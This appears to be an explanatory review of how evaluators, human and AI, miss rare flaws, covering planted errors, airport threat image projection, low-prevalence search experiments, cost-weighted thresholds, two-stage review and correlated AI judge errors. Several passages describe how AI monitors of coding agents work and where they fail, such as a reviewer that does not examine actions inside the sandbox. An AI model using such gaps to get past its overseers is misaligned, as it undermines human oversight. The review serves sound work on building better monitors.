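*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of human labels by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range consistent with the labels. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence cut the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. But a labelled sample with no flaws is consistent with almost any value for the judge's recall. In a poster for a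 2026 conference, Lee and colleagues report that no judge they tested on chatbot responses was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat using the human labels alone.

### Planted errors

Planting known flaws avoids the search for rare ones. A developer can insert 400 flaws into otherwise harmless outputs, run the judge, and count how many it catches. If it catches 80%, the 95% confidence interval extends about four percentage points either way. If flaws occur naturally in 0.1% of outputs, getting the same precision would take full reviews of about 400,000 outputs.

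In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) used planted errors to check two AI judges. The study needed pairs of texts that differed in only one respect, such as a surgeon's biography rewritten with the gender changed. An edit entered the study only if both judges accepted it. To test which errors the judges would miss, Klein took edits that both had accepted, added one known error to each, and resubmitted them, using 50 edits for each type of error in each data set.

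| Planted error | Share accepted by both judges |
|---|---|
| Occupation changed | 0% |
| Text garbled | 0–10% |
| Opinion reversed | 6–8% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 16–18% |
| Gender cues mixed | 18% |
| Minor fact changed | 52–88% |
| No error added | 86–94% |

The judges caught most of the serious errors. Their high miss rate for minor facts isn't a real failure, because the rules allowed small changes of meaning. They missed none of the changed occupations, but by the rule of three their true miss rate there could still be about 6%. In the last row, which serves as a control, the judges rejected 6% to 14% of edits that they had accepted before and that Klein hadn't changed, so some of the apparent catches may be noise.

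The test also showed how much the study depended on one judge. Used alone, one judge accepted 58% to 68% of the edits that made an opinion stronger or weaker, while the other accepted 18%.

If a judge sees many outputs together, a large number of planted flaws could make it more likely than usual to flag an output, so planted flaws should be about as rare as real ones.

#### Planted flaws may be easier to find

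Planting more flaws narrows the confidence interval, but the interval doesn't account for any difference between planted flaws and real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes some ways that bugs researchers insert into software can look unnatural, such as having computer-generated variable names or steps that don't fit the rest of the program.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared how often AI reviewers miss real and planted bugs in code that describes computer chips. Twelve AI models reviewed versions of the same chip designs with each kind of bug. The real bugs came from code written by language models, and the planted ones were made by changing a single operation in correct code. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), and ten of the twelve models missed more of the real ones. This is probably because a planted bug changes one visible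 symbol, while a language model's bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right. With only 42 designs, the ratio is uncertain, but a developer who relied on the planted bugs would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of about three.

Planted errors also cover only the kinds somebody has thought of. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that checks AI answers to database questions. They tested each check by taking correct answers and planting the failure it was built to catch. But the real failure that worries them most is a query that runs without errors and answers a different question from the one the user asked. On the AI's own answers to 1,534 questions, the system's overall score only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5).

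A judge's measured recall can depend on the mix of failures in the test. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), a judge caught 90% of planted failures that contradicted a source but only 28% of badly written instructions. Its recall would be 84% on a test with nine source contradictions for every badly written instruction, and 34% with the proportions reversed. Either figure would apply to real outputs only if they had the same mix of failures as the test.

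Planted flaws can also make a judge look worse if some of them aren't really flaws. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a fault in the program that generated false answers left them about two words long, and none was valid. One judge scored 61% on the broken set and 100% on a smaller repaired one. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), human reviewers found that only six of nine apparent misses were genuine. In RTLReviewBench, most models seemed to miss one type of bug 30% to 50% of the time, but a similar check showed that faulty labels explained much of that.

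Developers can make planted flaws more realistic by copying real incidents, or by having the AI system they are monitoring write the flawed outputs itself. They can also rerun the judge on real flaws discovered by other means, such as customer complaints, and compare its recall on those with its recall on the planted ones. Klein did something similar with edited restaurant reviews, where people had already recorded whether each edit worked. The judges rejected 84% of the failed edits, a somewhat lower rate than for most of the serious planted errors in the other data sets. Neither test includes real flaws that nobody has noticed, so the known ones are still a biased sample.

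## Do planted targets reduce misses by human screeners?

Planted targets can show how many targets an evaluator misses, but they might also help it miss fewer. If people overlook weapons partly because they don't expect any, regularly showing them fake ones could change what they expect. The idea predates airport security. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar operators and factory inspectors.

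### How airports plant fake weapons

Many airports use software called threat image projection, or TIP. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at one European airport. Each type of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 images of bombs, guns, knives and other forbidden items. For 2.9% of passengers' bags, the software chose an image at random and added it to the X-ray.

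A screener who suspects a forbidden item presses a button, and the software immediately reveals whether it has added a fake one. If it has, the screener checks the bag again without the fake. If it hasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. The software records whether the screener found or missed each fake item.

Airports use these records to measure performance. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under European Union rules, screeners who find too few fakes must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. In the United States, managers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) must check the scores every month and retrain anyone below a secret target, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

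TIP also trains screeners by giving them practice with items they rarely see and feedback the job otherwise lacks. Its third use is to make weapons seem more common, which might counteract the low-prevalence effect.

TIP could succeed at one of these uses and fail at another, for example by ranking screeners accurately without making any of them better at finding real bombs. The US aviation regulator recognised this early. Its *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) described trials planned at airports in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila to test separately whether TIP improved detection and whether it could monitor individual screeners.

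### Does it work in airports?

The best field evidence is about how well planted targets measure screeners' performance. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake items shown to 728 screeners over four years. They first calculated how many fakes a screener must see before their score is reliable. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is noise. On average, it took about 125 fakes per screener to reach 0.7 and about 214 to reach 0.8. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job.

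The average screener saw 345 fakes in six months, or about 58 a month. By the formula Buser and colleagues used, only about half of the variation in monthly scores would reflect real differences between screeners. If American screeners see fakes at a similar rate, the TSA's monthly checks will send some of them for retraining because of bad luck.

They then compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real forbidden items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. For someone who would otherwise find 79%, that means finding about 85%.

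The scores are therefore some evidence of how well a screener finds real weapons. But the software recorded only hits and misses, so a screener who flags many harmless bags could do well on both measures without being any better at recognising weapons. Screeners also found a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

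One reason may be that some fakes are easy to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 TIP images. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had an obvious flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common for items in open trays (65%) than in bags (8%). The screeners knew that every image contained a fake, so they may have noticed flaws that they would miss at work. Even so, Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could learn to look for signs of fakery instead of weapons.

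There is much less evidence that TIP improves the detection of real threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Catchpole and others in which detection rose at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that didn't. Screeners also said TIP made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt TIP may differ in other ways, such as how they train their staff.

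US official reports don't establish whether TIP reduces misses. GAO found that some airports had failed to report TIP results between 2009 and 2014, and TSA officials said they did not systematically analyse test results for national trends. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) told a congressional committee that the results of its covert tests were "disappointing and troubling". Those results are classified, and the tests covered the whole checkpoint without comparing screeners who used TIP with screeners who didn't.

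TIP may do little to raise screeners' expectations of finding a target, because even with fake items in 2.9% of bags, targets are still rare enough that people miss many of them in laboratory studies. But on the logarithmic scale used in signal detection theory, going from one weapon in 100,000 bags to 2.9% is a bigger change than going from 2.9% to 50%.

That change matters only if screeners treat fakes as evidence about real weapons. Buser and colleagues suggest that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it hasn't added anything. Those screeners would expect more fakes but no more bombs. Frequent covert tests could help because they put a real suspicious object in the bag.

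### Bursts of common targets

Laboratory experiments can show more directly whether planting reduces misses. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues trained volunteers on 300 simulated baggage scans, half of which contained a weapon. The volunteers then searched 1,000 scans at 2% prevalence without feedback, interspersed with ten bursts of 40 scans at 50% prevalence with feedback after every answer. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the volunteers missed no more weapons in the low-prevalence scans than in the bursts.

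But false alarms also rose, and sensitivity (d') stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly made people's criterion more lenient. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the bursts as the only one of seven remedies in the 2007 study that increased detection.

Feedback usually makes the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues explain that feedback helped here because people got it only during the bursts, when half of the scans contained a target.

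Two later studies tested bursts on professionals, one on cervical cancer screeners and the other on newly trained airport screeners. In both, the screeners became more willing to report a target and remained so on the low-prevalence items after the burst. Their sensitivity also increased, unlike in the 2007 experiment.

The method has practical drawbacks. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen items, so a screener would need frequent bursts. The 2007 experiment used one burst for every 100 ordinary scans, and its planted weapons outnumbered those in the ordinary scans by ten to one.

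### Planted targets scattered through the work

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets work as well when scattered among ordinary items, as in TIP. Volunteers looked for a letter T among 12 shapes, most or all of which were Ls. Each person searched 250 displays at 10% prevalence without feedback, and another 250 with 50 extra displays added. For 50 of the 102 people in the final analysis, the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered at random. The other 52 saw the extra displays together halfway through, and 25 of the 50 contained a T. After each extra display, people saw a message saying whether it had contained a T, and a red circle marked the T if there was one.

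Both versions raised the hit rate for the ordinary targets, with no reliable difference between them. People also took longer to answer "no", about 3.0 seconds compared with 2.8. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition.

Becker and colleagues suggest that planting may have improved sensitivity, because hits rose without a rise in false alarms. This is weak evidence because there were so few false alarms to begin with. Suppose a person finds 68% of targets with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If they then become lenient enough to find 76%, with no change in sensitivity (d'), their false-alarm rate would rise only to about 1.8%, and these experiments might not detect such a small increase.

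#### The planted targets have to match

Real screeners look for many kinds of target, so it matters whether planting one kind helps with the others. Becker and colleagues tested this in their next experiment, which had 160 people in the final analysis. Participants looked for either a T or an O. Half of the other shapes were Ls, which resemble a T, and half were Qs, which resemble an O. Each target appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary displays. The researchers added 50 planted displays and varied how many of them contained each target.

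The table shows how much planting helped people find a letter in the ordinary displays. Cohen's d measures this benefit as the average gain in hit rate divided by how much that gain varied between people. The middle column, calculated from the design, shows how common the letter was, counting the planted displays.

| Share of planted displays with this letter | Share of all displays with this letter | Benefit (Cohen's d) |
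|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

When all the planted displays contained a T, people found more Ts but no more Os. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets need to resemble the real ones. But planting only Ts also made Os rarer, from 10% of displays to 7.5% (middle column), which could explain some of the failure to generalise. The drop was small, though, so if planting had made people search more thoroughly for everything, they would probably still have found more Os.

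Chen and Howe report a similar result from the 2007 study, in which a tool that appeared often helped people find a rarer tool, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of scans didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. An exact match doesn't seem necessary, because the guns and knives in the bursts were different examples from those in the ordinary scans.

#### Where people looked

To find out how planting helps, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 people as they searched displays of 24 shapes. One letter appeared in 80% of the planted displays and the other in 20%. In another experiment, 81 people searched displays of 12 shapes. The researchers used the same mix but gave only some participants feedback on the planted displays. The table shows the share of ordinary targets that people found.

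| Experiment | Letter | Without planted targets | With planted targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Both | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Feedback | Both | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| Feedback | Planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Feedback | Planted seldom | 66.9% | 69.9% (gain not significant) |

The gains are real but modest. Even in the best case, people still missed about a fifth of the targets.

Eye tracking showed that most of the gain came from people looking at more of the targets. The share of target displays in which they never looked at the target fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for 5.3 points of the 7.6-point rise in the hit rate. The share in which they looked at the target but didn't report it showed no reliable change.

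Planting changed where people looked, but it barely changed how much of the display they searched. When there was no target, they looked at about 16.8 of the 24 shapes before answering "no", compared with 16.5 without planting. When most of the planted targets were Ts, people looked at Ls more than Qs for roughly their first 12 glances, and when most were Os, they favoured Qs. This fits the explanation that rarity affects what attracts attention, and it would explain why planting one letter did little to help people find the other.

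Planting targets may also make people search longer in some tasks. Participants took longer to answer "no" in the other three experiments, and Becker and colleagues don't rule out that a higher threshold for giving up explains part of the benefit.

The findings suggest that planting images of mostly guns could do little to help airport screeners find an unusual bomb. But letters are much simpler than weapons. A varied set of fake weapons might make screeners more alert to weapons in general, though Becker and colleagues say this still needs testing.

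#### Perceived prevalence or feedback?

The last experiment tested whether planted targets work because of the feedback or because they make targets seem more common. Some people got feedback on the planted displays, while for the others those displays looked like any other. Planting helped both groups, and their gains did not differ significantly. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common.

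Planting targets clearly can work without feedback, but the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate contribution from feedback. Without feedback, people improved only on the letter that was planted often. With feedback, they also seemed to improve on the other letter, though the reported p-value of 0.042 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

The group that received feedback found 75.1% of targets overall, compared with 68.0% for the other group. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback improves performance, perhaps through motivation. But these figures include the displays without planting, for which neither group got feedback, and the gap was not reliably larger when planted targets were present. The feedback group may simply have been better at the task.

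Giving feedback still makes practical sense, because people who got none missed about 30% of the planted targets, and a target they miss can't make targets seem more common to them.

### Planted cases or a second reader?

Reading planted cases takes time that a screening service could spend on something else. Chen and Howe tested this trade-off with a simplified version of breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe proposed using one initial reader per image and spending the time saved on planted cases.

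The volunteers were not radiologists, and they searched for shapes hidden in visual noise. Targets appeared in 4% of images in the condition with two readers and in 44% in the condition with one reader and planted cases. The planted targets looked identical to the real ones, and the volunteers knew that the researchers had added them to make targets more common. The volunteers got feedback only on the planted cases.

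When the target was a T, planting probably increased hits and may have increased false alarms. Evidence that it improved sensitivity was weak, with odds of about 3 to 1 in favour. When the target was a blurry disc, meant to look more like a tumour, planting probably increased hits too, but false alarms almost tripled to about 20%. Sensitivity was about the same as with two readers. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

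This result looks less encouraging than the one from Becker and colleagues, but Chen and Howe compared planting with a second reader, which is a harder standard to beat than Becker and colleagues' baseline of no planting. Planted cases roughly made up for the loss of a trained person.

The rules for combining verdicts also differed. Double screening counted a target as found if at least two of three people reported it. The planted version required the single initial reader to report it and at least one of two reviewers to agree. If each person independently had an 80% chance of recognising a target, double screening would find about 90% of targets and the planted version about 77%. The planted version probably found more targets despite its stricter rule, so planting may have changed the initial readers' behaviour more than the final results suggest.

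The two experiments also used different targets. A T is easy to tell from an L when looked at directly, so people who become more willing to report Ts raise few extra false alarms. They raise many more when they become more willing to report blurry discs, which can look just like the noise around them. Real tumours are often hard to distinguish from normal tissue, so the result with discs is probably the better guide to mammography. But both experiments were small, with seven pairs of initial readers in each.

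Chen and Howe were looking for better sensitivity, and they considered a 20% false-alarm rate too high for cancer screening. Where misses do enough harm, a more lenient criterion is useful even if sensitivity (d') stays the same. But a screening service could also try to make its staff more lenient by telling them to flag more cases, without planting any targets.

### Other ways to reduce misses

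Misleading feedback has much the same effect as bursts. In an experiment by Schwark and colleagues, people who were falsely told that they had missed targets in 20% of the displays they had correctly passed then found more targets but raised more false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found the same with mammograms at 4% prevalence. People missed fewer cancers after reading that they were missing about 40% while most people missed 20%, but they raised more false alarms, and sensitivity did not reliably change. False feedback about both kinds of error increased false alarms without reducing misses. Professionals would also stop believing such feedback once they learned it was false.

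People in that study also missed fewer cancers when the instructions emphasised the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people search for letters but not for cancers.

The evidence on double reading is mixed. In the 2007 study, two people together missed about as many targets as the better of the two would have alone, because they tended to miss the same ones. A 2021 study by Kunar and colleagues found that a second reader reduced misses at low prevalence. The benefit presumably depends on how often two readers overlook the same targets.

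Forcing people to slow down and showing them the display in two halves have both mostly failed to reduce misses. Even showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough or reduce the low-prevalence effect.

The most striking improvement came from changing the instructions. Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was present (*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, 2022). In three experiments with about 40 people each, there was a strong low-prevalence effect with the usual instructions and no detectable effect with the new ones. When a target was present, people often picked it.

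However, this method also makes people pick out an object in every harmless bag, so someone still has to decide whether that object is a weapon. In 2025 Gillies and Kosovicheva added that step, asking people to choose the most target-like item and then say whether it was a target. The low-prevalence effect returned in the yes-or-no answers. Rarity can apparently make people reject an object even after choosing it as the most suspicious, as they would under a stricter criterion.

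## Which remedies work for AI evaluators?

Many remedies that help people find rare targets work by making them more willing to report one. Developers can get the same effect with an AI evaluator directly, by lowering its cut-off for reporting a flaw or changing its instructions. But this helps only if the evaluator already rates the flawed output as at least slightly suspicious. Misses with other causes need other remedies.

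| Cause of the misses | Possible remedy | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator requires too much evidence | A lower threshold, with a second check on what it flags | The flaw looks harmless to the evaluator |
| It has learned from too few examples | Training on planted or deliberately sought flaws | Real flaws differ from the training examples |
| The input is very long | Splitting, repeated checks, reminders | The evidence is spread over distant parts |
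| It has nowhere to record the flaw, or its findings have no effect | Specific checklists and a route to a decision | The evaluator never notices the flaw |

### Setting the threshold by cost

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which is about security alerts, gives a simple rule for an evaluator that outputs accurate probabilities:

flag if probability of a flaw ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

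The cut-off is 1% if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, and 0.01% if it does 9,999 times as much. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula because the probability of a flaw already reflects it.

When people have to check the findings, their time counts too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI code reviewer at OpenAI that should report a problem only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of checking it and the damage from a possible false alarm. Rearranging their formula gives a cut-off:

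probability > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

A single probability cut-off for reporting findings can't suit both minor and catastrophic flaws. Suppose checking a finding takes five minutes, and the patience lost to a false alarm is as bad as losing another ten. A bug that would waste 20 minutes is then worth reporting only if it is at least 50% likely to be real. A bug that would delete a database and waste 10,000 minutes, or about four weeks of work, is worth reporting even if it is only 0.15% likely to be real.

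OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall from the code reviewer it gives developers in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. This trade-off is sensible for ordinary bugs, but it is a reason to give catastrophic flaws a separate, much lower threshold for flagging. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the checks OpenAI uses while training a coding model can be more sensitive than this reviewer.

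Very low cut-offs can work when false alarms do little harm. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues built a classifier to stop a story-writing model from adding sentences in which someone is hurt. They set the cut-off for rejecting a sentence at about 0.2%. On ordinary story text, even their first classifier missed only two of 2,447 injuries, though it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Readers barely noticed any loss of quality, because the model could write another sentence. A coding agent whose action is rejected can often, but not always, find another way to do the job.

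No reasonable cut-off will catch a harmful flaw if the evaluator gives it a very low probability of being harmful. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) trained detectors on six of seven families of web attack and tested them on the seventh. When the seventh was path traversal, in which a request tries to read files that a website isn't meant to share, one detector gave 37% to 60% of the attacks a probability below 5% over ten training runs. A 5% cut-off, which would be right if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, would have let all of those attacks through.

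The choice of target also matters. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) measures the risk of a cut-off by the false omission rate, which is the share of passed items that are bad. If only 0.1% of outputs are flawed, an evaluator that passes everything has a false omission rate of 0.1%, so it would meet a developer's target of "below 1%" without catching a single flaw.

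### Two-stage review

A low threshold produces many false alarms, and a second check can remove some of them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are flawed, and a first check that takes little compute catches 95% of the flawed outputs and flags 5% of the harmless ones. It sends 95 flawed outputs and 4,995 harmless ones to the second check. It misses the other five flawed outputs, and no later check can catch them. About 1.9% of the outputs sent to the second check are flawed, compared with 0.1% at the start.

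Suppose the second check is a slower, more careful judge that finds 90% of flaws and flags 2% of harmless outputs. The table shows how the result depends on whether the two stages make the same mistakes.

| Arrangement | Outputs the careful judge reads | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge alone | 100,000 | 90 | 1,998 |
| Two stages, independent errors | 5,090 | about 86 | about 100 |
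| Two stages, errors overlap completely | 5,090 | 90 | 1,998 |

If the two stages make independent errors, the first stage screens out 95% of the harmless outputs that the careful judge would wrongly flag. It screens out none of them if the errors overlap completely, so the system then gives the same verdicts as the careful judge alone, although it still uses much less compute.

Neither version finds more flaws than the careful judge would by itself. They can improve recall indirectly if the savings are used for a better second judge or a lower cut-off in the first stage.

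To catch more flaws, developers can instead pass an output only if two evaluators both classify it as harmless. *HydroJEV* (2026), a paper on cyber-attacks and faults in water networks, describes a system that accepts a fast model's verdict of harmless only if a second, different classifier agrees. Everything else goes to a language model for review. Under this kind of rule, a flaw gets through only if both evaluators miss it, so the rule helps less when they tend to miss the same flaws.

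#### AI judges share many of their errors

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

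k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Majority voting gave an accuracy of 72.0%, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of rare flaws. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 4%. With a correlation of 0.391, both would miss about 10%. However, people often disagree about Kohli's sentence pairs, and the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Judges' errors might be less correlated on clear-cut flaws, or more correlated on flaws that none of them has learned to recognise.

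A judge may also share blind spots with a similar model whose work it reviews. Trębacz and colleagues note that the same underlying model writes and reviews the code in OpenAI's system. When they gave the reviewer less time to reason, its recall on known problems fell faster for AI-written code than for human-written code. Shared blind spots could explain this, but bugs in AI-written code may also take more reasoning to find.

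#### Two-stage systems in use

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-stage system for choosing between two AI responses. Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities without written reasoning, judged each pair first, and GPT-6 then judged the 31% of pairs on which Jev was least confident. The system was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. On harder tasks, it had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 to match GPT-6's accuracy, and saved only a quarter of the cost.

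Each of those pairs had a better response, so the study provides little evidence about rare flaws. Its rule could even be dangerous for them. If a judge gives a command a 95% chance of being harmless, the rule could accept that verdict, even though a 5% chance of losing a database justifies a second check. Developers should use the cost-weighted cut-off to send items to the second stage when the risk is too high, not merely when the first judge is unsure. Confident mistakes would still get through. On those pairs, 12% to 21% of Jev's errors came with at least 90% confidence.

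Kisielewicz and colleagues tested Jev on the more relevant problem of spotting attacks in mostly harmless web traffic. When allowed to send 5% of harmless requests to a second stage, Jev also sent at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. When allowed to send only 0.1%, it sent 82% to 97% of the attacks, depending on the family. Jev may have seen these well-known attacks in training, although it also flagged all nine test attacks that became public after its release. But it flagged 37% of requests in which the researchers had replaced the attack with a legitimate value, so it was partly reacting to the requests' unusual form.

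A weak first-stage detector can filter out real flaws before a better detector checks them. *WebOverlay* (2026) describes putting a detector that needs little compute in front of a better one that looks for pop-ups and banners covering web pages. Halving the number of pages that reached the better detector caused the system to miss about a third of the real overlays. The paper recommends running the better detector on every page unless the system is overloaded. By contrast, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a 2025 system whose first stage was a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. That system kept most of a language-model classifier's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

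The first stage can be a fixed limit on access instead of a model. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most of its actions in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. An AI reviewer called Auto-review examines only the actions that need more access. OpenAI reports that Auto-review approves about 99% of these, and that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. A fixed limit is unlikely to share a language model's blind spots, but Auto-review doesn't examine actions inside the sandbox, so it can't catch damage the agent does there.

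OpenAI also reports 99.3% recall on a set of attacks such as stealing passwords, and 96.1% on a harder test. The 96.1% is still impressive, but it isn't the share of dangerous actions that Auto-review would stop, because the harder test counts a success if Auto-review rejects any action in a harmful session, even a harmless action. A reviewer that rejected 1% of actions at random would succeed on about 18% of harmful sessions with 20 reviewed actions.

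### Training on planted and deliberately sought flaws

Resampling and logit adjustment help a classifier make better use of the rare examples it has, but they can't supply new ones. *Removable Defects* (2026) points out that the shortage of examples gets worse as the stakes rise. If a disaster would do ten times as much damage, developers can tolerate only a tenth of the miss rate, and they need about ten times as many labelled disasters to show they have achieved it. A well-run system produces few examples because it prevents disasters, so developers have to get them from past incidents, simulations or other systems' failures.

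In *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that developers deliberately search for situations in which an AI system does something catastrophic, add each one to the training data as a bad example, and retrain until the search finds no more. Nobody can search every possible situation, so he suggested training a second AI system to look for the failures. He warned that this had serious problems and probably wouldn't be enough on its own. One difficulty is that someone must be able to recognise a catastrophe when the search finds one.

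Ziegler and colleagues tried a version of this on their injury classifier. Contractors wrote injury descriptions that the classifier failed to flag, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and contractors then found more with a tool that suggested which words to change. After the researchers trained the classifier on all of these examples, the time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

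On ordinary text, though, the classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries both before and after this training. That left almost no room to improve, so the study can't show whether the gains carry over to naturally occurring flaws. The team's researchers could still find blatant failures with tactics different from the contractors'.

#### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* offers better evidence on this question. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. OpenAI then trained a new critic, mostly on this altered code, to write reviews that people rated highly.

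Training on inserted bugs carried over at least partly to natural ones. On natural bugs that people had already noticed in ChatGPT's code, the critic found more real problems and raised fewer false ones than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. In an automated evaluation, critics that OpenAI trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both kinds. But the basic critic was sometimes less thorough on natural bugs than the full version of ChatGPT, which had much more training. The test also left out natural bugs that nobody had noticed.

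Another experiment came closer to those. OpenAI ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without the critic's help, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The first group included only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, so the comparison doesn't measure its recall, but the critic clearly found real errors that people had missed.

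#### More realistic flaws

OpenAI noted that inserted bugs were quite different from natural ones, and later researchers have tried to make inserted bugs more natural. *BugPilot* (2025) asked a coding agent to add features to existing software and kept the bugs it introduced by accident. Models trained to fix these accidental bugs did 2% better than models trained on deliberate ones, with half as many training examples. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) trained a model to insert bugs on 10,310 pairs of correct and faulty programs written by people. But both projects are about fixing bugs, and a model that has been told a bug is present has an easier job than an evaluator that must notice one.

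Making planted errors realistic may not be enough to teach evaluators to catch real ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and trained the models to correct them. This barely improved performance, even on simple tasks. The models were worse at correcting their own mistakes than the inserted ones, even when the inserted mistakes covered most of the kinds they made themselves. Martin and Roger (May 2026) also found that training judges on planted examples helped with similar cases but not reliably with different ones.

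The web-attack study shows the same limit more precisely. Within the 5% budget, the detector caught nearly all path traversal attacks when its training included them, but only 50% to 81%, depending on the training run, when its training covered only the other six attack families. This suggests that training an evaluator on many ways to delete files may do little to help it notice a leaked password.

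A model can also learn to recognise signs that a flaw was planted. In the attack collection that Kisielewicz and colleagues started from, every attack used the same request template, so a classifier could separate attacks from normal traffic perfectly without using the text of the attacks. After the researchers moved the attacks into real requests, that classifier did no better than chance. Developers can run the same check by masking the flaw and testing whether a classifier can still pick out the altered outputs.

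Trębacz and colleagues describe the 2025 successor to OpenAI's critic, a model further trained for code review. When people evaluated its comments on real changes to popular open-source software, they judged a smaller share to be wrong or unimportant than for GPT-5 without that training. This is direct evidence of better precision on natural code, but it doesn't show how many serious flaws the reviewer missed or whether inserted bugs contributed to the improvement.

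### Splitting long inputs

A developer can counter dilution by giving the judge smaller pieces. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's experiments, models generally found more harmful sentences when they judged them one at a time instead of in long lists, but they also flagged more harmless ones. False alarms also add up across pieces. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another, has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a harmless log split into 100 pieces. Splitting therefore works best with a second check that covers more of the log.

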